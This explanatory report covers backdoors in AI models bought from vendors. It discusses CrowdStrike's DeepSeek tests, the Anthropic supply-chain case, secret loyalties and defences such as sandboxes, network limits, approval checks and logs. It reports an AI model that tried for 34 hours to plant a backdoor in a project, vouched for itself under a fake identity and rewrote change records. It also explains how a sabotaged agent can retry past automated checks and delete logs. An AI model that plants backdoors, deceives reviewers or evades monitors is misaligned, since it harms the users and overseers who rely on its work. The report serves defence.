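Contracts and insurance work when a vendor would rather take precautions than pay damages. A vendor that sabotages its own product, by choice or because its government insists, may not care about the damages. Its paperwork can also look just like an honest vendor's. If both kinds of vendor are equally likely to supply a document, receiving it doesn't change the odds of a backdoor.

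The odds of sabotage before any check then matter a great deal, and the buyer has little to base them on except who the vendor is, what it would gain from sabotage and who could put pressure on it. Most public debate concerns Chinese models. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese developer might have no lawful way to refuse an order to plant a backdoor. That is a reason to assume higher odds, but how much higher is guesswork because no case has been publicly confirmed.

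### Less secure code for Tibet

The best-known evidence about a particular Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a US company that sells AI security products, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. It ran the model itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the answers.

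The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and told the model who the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". They tried 121 combinations of customer, place and group, all irrelevant to the task, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model scored the security of every answer. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

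R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent in relative terms, which is about 8 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, whereas Western models almost never refused.

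Luck could account for some of this. Each combination produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250, the gap for Tibet, measured in standard errors, is

$$z = \frac{0.272 - 0.190}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.231 \times 0.769 / 250}} \approx 2.2,$$

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. A gap that wide would appear by luck about 3 percent of the time. But with about 120 combinations to compare against the baseline, three or four such gaps should turn up even if none of the added words had any effect. CrowdStrike says several of its results were statistically significant, but names no test and no correction for the number of comparisons. Still, luck would not favour subjects that the Chinese government finds sensitive, and it can't explain a 45 percent refusal rate.

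CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model trained to comply may have learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which suggests an intent that CrowdStrike did not allege.

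Deliberate sabotage would explain the choice of victims but little else. By the measures used for laboratory backdoors, the behavior would have an attack success rate of 0.27 and a false trigger rate of 0.19, and its triggers are among the first words a suspicious tester would try. A side effect of training seems the most likely explanation. No replication or detailed rebuttal appears to have been published, although the weights are public and anyone with enough hardware could repeat the test.

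An organisation that works with Uyghurs should avoid R1 for coding whatever the cause. The cause matters more for other buyers, because a saboteur might have planted other triggers nobody has thought of, while a side effect of political training would mostly be limited to political subjects.

### What the US government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security flaws and censorship might endanger users and national security.

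According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, one version of DeepSeek's R1 was 12 times as likely as US models to let malicious instructions hijack an agent. When testers used tricks to get round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models.

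These are good reasons not to give such a model access to sensitive systems, but they aren't evidence of a backdoor. Hijacking is prompt injection rather than sabotage, and a developer that did little safety training would get the same results as one that sabotaged its model. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked CAISI to consider possible backdoors in adversaries' models, but NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation doesn't mention a search for hidden triggers. A buyer therefore can't conclude from the evaluation that the model has a backdoor or that it doesn't.

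### Bans and their reasons

Governments mostly restricted DeepSeek before CAISI or CrowdStrike published anything, and for other reasons.

| Who acted | What they restricted | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data-protection authority, January 2025 | DeepSeek's app and its use of Italians' data | The company gave inadequate answers about personal data |
| Taiwan, early 2025 | Use by government agencies | Data could leak across the border |
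| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek products on federal government devices | Data collection, and possible orders from a foreign government |
| US Congress, in the defence law for 2026 | DeepSeek's AI on Defense Department systems | National security |

The first three objections mainly concern where users' data goes. They are strong against an app that sends every conversation to China, but much weaker against the same model running offline on the buyer's own computers. A backdoor is a concern in both cases. The US has no general ban on private use, though *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on these models "dangerous and shortsighted".

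### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department applied its powers against supply-chain sabotage to an American vendor, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and on 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

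Both laws cover sabotage, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Which acts count | To sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | To sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
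| What it decided | The designation was unlawful (27 August) | The exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

The department's case began with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be running a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that this operation was the capture of Venezuela's president.

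Anthropic answered that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and could not see the department's prompts. Claude does not update itself. Anthropic must train a new model to change it, and the department and its contractors test that model before approving it. The government then dropped its claim about remote access and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version.

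The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejects that argument. Judge Rita Lin held that the narrower law targets "covert acts or hacks", not an open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

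Lin also faulted the department for not explaining why testing each new model before deployment wouldn't be enough. The technical evidence supports the department on this point better than its own record did, because tests can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. But this limit applies equally to every other vendor's models, so it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals applied the broader law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and that the department could not be sure the model would work as needed. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic's lack of remote access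 did not persuade the judges otherwise, because the department would eventually need newer versions, which Anthropic would also train.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues that the majority has turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

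On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the broader law remains in force.

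Neither court found a backdoor in Claude. Under the appeals court's reading, a vendor can become a supply-chain risk because of restrictions it has openly disclosed, which a buyer could test for, negotiate over or avoid by going elsewhere. Another buyer who sees the designation therefore learns a good deal about the vendor's relations with the Defense Department but almost nothing about whether its models contain hidden behaviour.

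### Secret loyalties

A vendor's leaders may have interests of their own, wherever the company is based. Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's findings alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, under the heading "DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line". Users can at least see that kind of favouritism, but a model with a secret loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger define it, covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to operate normally.

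*AI Integrity* (2026) calls sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat of this kind. A model with such a loyalty would need no trigger, because it would work out for itself how to help its beneficiary in each new situation and how to avoid detection. Searching for triggers would therefore not reveal the loyalty.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that this risk is serious. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI systems take over much of that work, a leader who secretly controls them needs far fewer people. Selling one model widely could place copies loyal to that leader in many companies and government agencies at once. If models help to train their successors, they could also pass on the loyalty without anyone repeating the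 original sabotage.

No model with such a loyalty has been confirmed outside the laboratory, and the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models was narrow. *AI Integrity* judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might soon develop them. It also left open whether poisoned pretraining data could instil such precise behaviour, which makes an outsider a less likely culprit than the vendor or an insider.

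A chief executive would probably need help from staff, who might expose the plan, but one employee could easily add the hundred or so poisoned examples that a simple backdoor can take. Nobody knows how many examples a flexible loyalty would take.

### Should buyers exclude vendors by origin?

Supporters of exclusion argue that it is the only rule a buyer can apply in practice. If no test, scan or record can rule out a backdoor, the buyer has to decide whom to trust, and it makes sense to start by excluding vendors that a hostile government can command. A domestic saboteur risks prison and lawsuits, while a foreign one acting on government orders may risk nothing. Exclusion is also easier to administer, because an agency with thousands of purchases can check a company's address much faster than it can investigate a model.

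Opponents reply that a vendor's location doesn't show whether its model has been sabotaged, and that the rule covers only one of the four possible culprits. An outsider can poison web pages that developers in every country collect. A file swapper can tamper with a model downloaded from an American company, and an insider can work at one. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence spread malicious code through a Texas company's software updates, so a rule against Russian software would not have stopped it.

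Exclusion can also leave a buyer with less to inspect. A company that chooses an American hosted model over a Chinese open-weight one can't scan the weights or run the model offline. Supporters of exclusion can fairly answer that scans miss things, and that a state with time and money is the kind of attacker that would test its backdoor against public scanners first.

Much of the disagreement comes down to what the buyer stands to lose. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the suspect vendor's model has a backdoor that somebody uses against this buyer, $p_2$ the same chance for the best alternative, $L$ the loss and $K$ the extra cost of the alternative, including any loss of quality. Exclusion pays if

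$$(p_1 - p_2)\,L > K.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of sabotage is 1 percent with the suspect vendor and 0.1 percent with the alternative. A defence ministry that could lose €1 billion should pay up to €9 million more for the alternative, while a retailer that could lose €1 million should pay no more than €9,000 extra. The same suspicion can therefore justify banning the vendor from military systems without justifying a ban for every business. If the alternative is no safer, perhaps because its maker has weak controls on its own staff, excluding the suspect vendor does not reduce the risk and is not worth any extra cost.

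A buyer who excludes vendors by country still has to decide what counts as a model's origin. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. The smaller model picked up R1's political bias, often in a more extreme form. An American company could train a model the same way and sell it under its own name, and a rule based only on the seller's location would not exclude it. The buyer would need to apply the rule to the declared base model and to every model that generated any of the training data.

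## How can a buyer limit the damage from a backdoor it missed?

A buyer can vet its vendors, scan their models and still end up running a backdoored one. If the model runs an agent, the damage depends mostly on how much access the buyer has given the agent. Zeng and colleagues, who built the Lazarus backdoor, observe that the agent's permissions, rather than the size of the edit, limit the harm. Even a short command can fetch an attacker's script and run it with all the agent's access. In OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source agent programs, that access includes the command line, the network and stored credentials by default. Zeng and colleagues compare this to letting the attacker log in remotely as the user.

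The buyer can limit these permissions without knowing the trigger, the payload or who planted the backdoor.

### What the agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. An agent that repairs failing tests needs to read and change one code repository, but it doesn't need the production database or a developer's cloud keys. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends credentials that expire when the job ends and a fresh permission check on every request. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the tasks companies now buy them for.

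Least privilege, which means giving a model only the access its job requires, limits what an attacker can steal or delete through a backdoor. It can't prevent misuse of the access the model does need, so a bank's AI support agent that can refund small charges can still refund charges it shouldn't.

A sandbox is an environment where the agent's commands run without access to the rest of the computer, so a malicious script can reach only the files the buyer put there. Anthropic warns users of its coding tool that a sandboxed agent can still alter any project folder it can write to and, if the sandbox has network access, leak anything it can read. Sandboxes take work to maintain because somebody has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

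The buyer can block all of an agent's outgoing connections except those to approved addresses. This usually stops a backdoored agent from fetching an attacker's script or sending out stolen files. It works less well if the approved list includes a site where anyone can publish, such as a public code host, because the attacker can put the script there. The buyer can instead keep its own copies of approved packages and let the agent download only those. If the vendor hosts the model, the agent has to send the vendor its prompts and the files it reads, so no network rule can keep them from a dishonest vendor.

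### Does human approval help?

The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) tightened Australia's government security manual, under which organisations should now require a person's approval before an AI application takes any sensitive or high-impact action. But people approve almost every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of the tool's permission requests.

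Anthropic also had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

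Adding the testers' reviews to the automated check would barely have helped. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, which would have raised the detection rate from 89 to 89.6 percent. People may do better on their own systems than on a research firm's test project, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Still, the gap between the testers and the check is too large for a buyer to rely on a stream of routine approvals.

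The automated check has limits too. The test commands were all clearly dangerous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an independent test on 128 ambiguous requests, the check missed 81 percent of the risky ones. The check also comes from the same company as the agent, so a buyer who suspects that company needs a check from somebody else.

What happens after a block matters a good deal. Anthropic's tool normally lets the agent look for another route and goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row. That suits an honest agent that made a poor choice, but it gives a sabotaged one more chances. If the check catches each attempt independently with probability 0.89, an agent that has to stop at the first block succeeds 11 percent of the time. One that can continue until the third block succeeds with probability

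$$1 - 0.89^3 \approx 0.30.$$

Stopping the agent at every block would be disruptive. Gusto, a payroll company that uses the tool, sees at least one block in about 10 percent of sessions. A sensible compromise is to stop the agent only for the most alarming attempts, such as running a script from an unknown server.

People would probably consider each approval request more carefully if they received fewer of them. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The buyer could therefore have a person approve the agent's plan and any action on a short list of serious ones, such as deleting records or opening a new network connection. The Australian Signals Directorate says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should write that list.

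Manual approval also slows work. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of the automated check submit about 25 percent more code changes than other users. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to switch, so it is only a rough measure of the slowdown.

### Logs and fixed versions

A log can expose a payload and show what it did, though it can't stop it. A useful log records the agent's inputs, commands, file changes and network connections, along with the hash of the model that was running. The agent must not be able to write to the log. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent with excessive access that is told in a single request to install a security patch and delete the firewall's logs, and does both. A payload could also delete logs to hide what it did. The directorate also acknowledges that agents produce so much repetitive log data that it is hard to find anything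 useful in it.

Pinning a version restricts an agent to a specific version of its model and software. It prevents an unapproved update from introducing a new backdoor but doesn't protect against one already in the approved version. The software also has to enforce the pin. In September 2026, the security company AIR Security revealed a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agents requested the approved version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

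Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing the weights with the declared base model again after every update. The buyer can also release each update to a few users first and expand from there. This limits how many people a bad update can hurt at first, but the trial may well end before the trigger appears. If one session in 10,000 contains the trigger, a trial of 500 sessions has only a 5 percent chance of including it. Staging the release also delays security fixes.

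### One command at two companies

Suppose a coding agent has a backdoor triggered by the name of a customer's payments project. A developer asks the agent to fix a failing test in that project, and the agent issues a command to download and run a script.

At the first company, the agent runs on the developer's laptop with all the developer's access. The script sends the attacker the source code, the cloud keys and the keys to the company's other repositories, then deletes the local log. The agent still fixes the test, so the developer notices nothing. The company may not find out until somebody uses the stolen keys, and by then it can't tell which session leaked them.

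At the second company, the new model is still on trial with 20 of the 400 developers. The automated check will probably block the command. If it doesn't, the command runs in a sandbox that holds one repository and a key that expires within the hour. The firewall refuses the connection because the server isn't on the approved list, so the script never arrives. The refused connection goes into a log on another machine and raises an alert, and an engineer stops the agent. The company loses an hour's work and the time it takes to investigate.

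The attacker could still do some damage by hosting the script on an approved site. The script would then run inside the sandbox, where it could alter the code and perhaps send that one project's source out through the same site. But the sandbox would contain no cloud keys or other repositories.

| Measure | Running a remote script | Stealing data | Insecure code or slanted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
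| Least privilege | Limits what the script can reach | Limits what there is to steal | No effect |
| Sandbox | Confines the script | Little help if the network is open | No effect |
| Network limits | Usually stop the download | Stop transfers to unapproved addresses | No effect |
| Approval of commands | Stops it if the checker notices | Stops it if the checker notices | Almost no effect |
| Logs | Show what ran | Show what left | Show which work to recheck |
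| Pinned versions | Keep out unapproved updates | Keep out unapproved updates | Keep out unapproved updates |

### Payloads that need no special access

Permissions can't stop a coding agent from writing a subtle security hole, because writing code is its job. They also can't stop an assistant whose job is to recommend suppliers from recommending the wrong one. The buyer has to check the code or recommendation before using it.

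Somebody other than the AI agent should review the agent's code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor. When challenged, the model used a fake second identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the project's record of changes. A company should therefore accept approvals only from accounts its agents can't create or control, and keep the record of changes where they can't edit it.

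Human reviewers also miss a lot. In a 2013 study, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes, and none found all seven. Automated security scanners and tests can catch some common mistakes, which leaves reviewers more time for code that handles passwords, payments or permissions.

The buyer can also have a second model review the code. This model should come from a different developer and be built on a different base model, so that one sabotaged file or dishonest vendor can't affect both. The reviewer should see only the code and a neutral description of the task, because the original request may contain the trigger, and a reviewer with the same backdoor might then approve the flaw.

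A buyer that uses a model for advice can put the same question to a second model and compare the answers, but ordinary disagreements can hide a backdoor. Suppose two models recommend different suppliers on 20 percent of normal requests. A backdoor in one of them favours a certain supplier when a request mentions a particular product, which raises disagreement on those requests to 85 percent. If one request in 200 mentions the product, the overall disagreement rate rises only to 20.3 percent. In 4,000 requests, though, the models would disagree on about 17 of the 20 that mention the product, instead of the expected 4. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance, even if the buyer checked thousands of products. The buyer should therefore compare disagreement rates by product, customer, language and date, though it will miss a trigger that doesn't match any of these categories.

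Two models can also fail together, because developers train on much of the same web text and one set of poisoned pages could reach both. If each model has a 1 percent chance of carrying a particular backdoor and the chances are independent, both carry it 1 time in 10,000. If the second model has a 50 percent chance of carrying the backdoor when the first does, both carry it 1 time in 200. Models also share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

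Having a second model answer every request roughly doubles the computing required and adds delay. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using stricter checks for riskier actions, so that several agents approve moderately risky ones and both agents and a person approve the riskiest.

### When a buyer suspects a backdoor

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to have a way to interrupt or halt an agent. The buyer should stop the agent as soon as a backdoor seems likely, then cancel every key the agent could reach, because a script that has already started may keep running after the agent stops.

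Next, the buyer should save an untouched copy of the checkpoint, tokenizer, chat template and any adapter as evidence, along with the logs, the settings and the exact input that preceded the strange behaviour. Investigators can then test the suspected trigger on the copy in isolation. A customer of a hosted model has no checkpoint to save, so it should save the answers and ask the vendor in writing to keep that version of the model.

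While investigators examine the model, the buyer can keep the service running by rolling back to an earlier version, but that version may contain the same backdoor. If investigators know the trigger, they should test it on the old version first. If they don't know it, switching to a model of different origin or doing the work by hand is safer. Either will be slow and awkward if nobody has practised it, so the buyer should choose and test the substitute in advance.

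The buyer should tell the vendor quickly, because other customers may be running the same model and the contract may require it. If the vendor is a suspect, the buyer should first secure its evidence and bring in an outside investigator, because a dishonest vendor could replace a hosted model within minutes of the warning.

Tracing the model's past work usually takes longest. The buyer searches its logs for the trigger and finds out what happened to each affected output, such as which products contain the code or which decisions relied on the advice. If 12 of 40,000 logged sessions contain the trigger, reviewers can start with those 12 and then look for near matches, since part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. If the trigger is unknown or the logs are poor, they may have to recheck everything important the model produced. The buyer should also look for other models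 trained on the model's output, since they may have picked up the backdoor.

Repairing the model is rarely worth the risk. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but can't remove them, so the main option for a flagged model is to discard it. The buyer should stop using the model but keep the preserved copy, which investigators, insurers or a court may want to examine.
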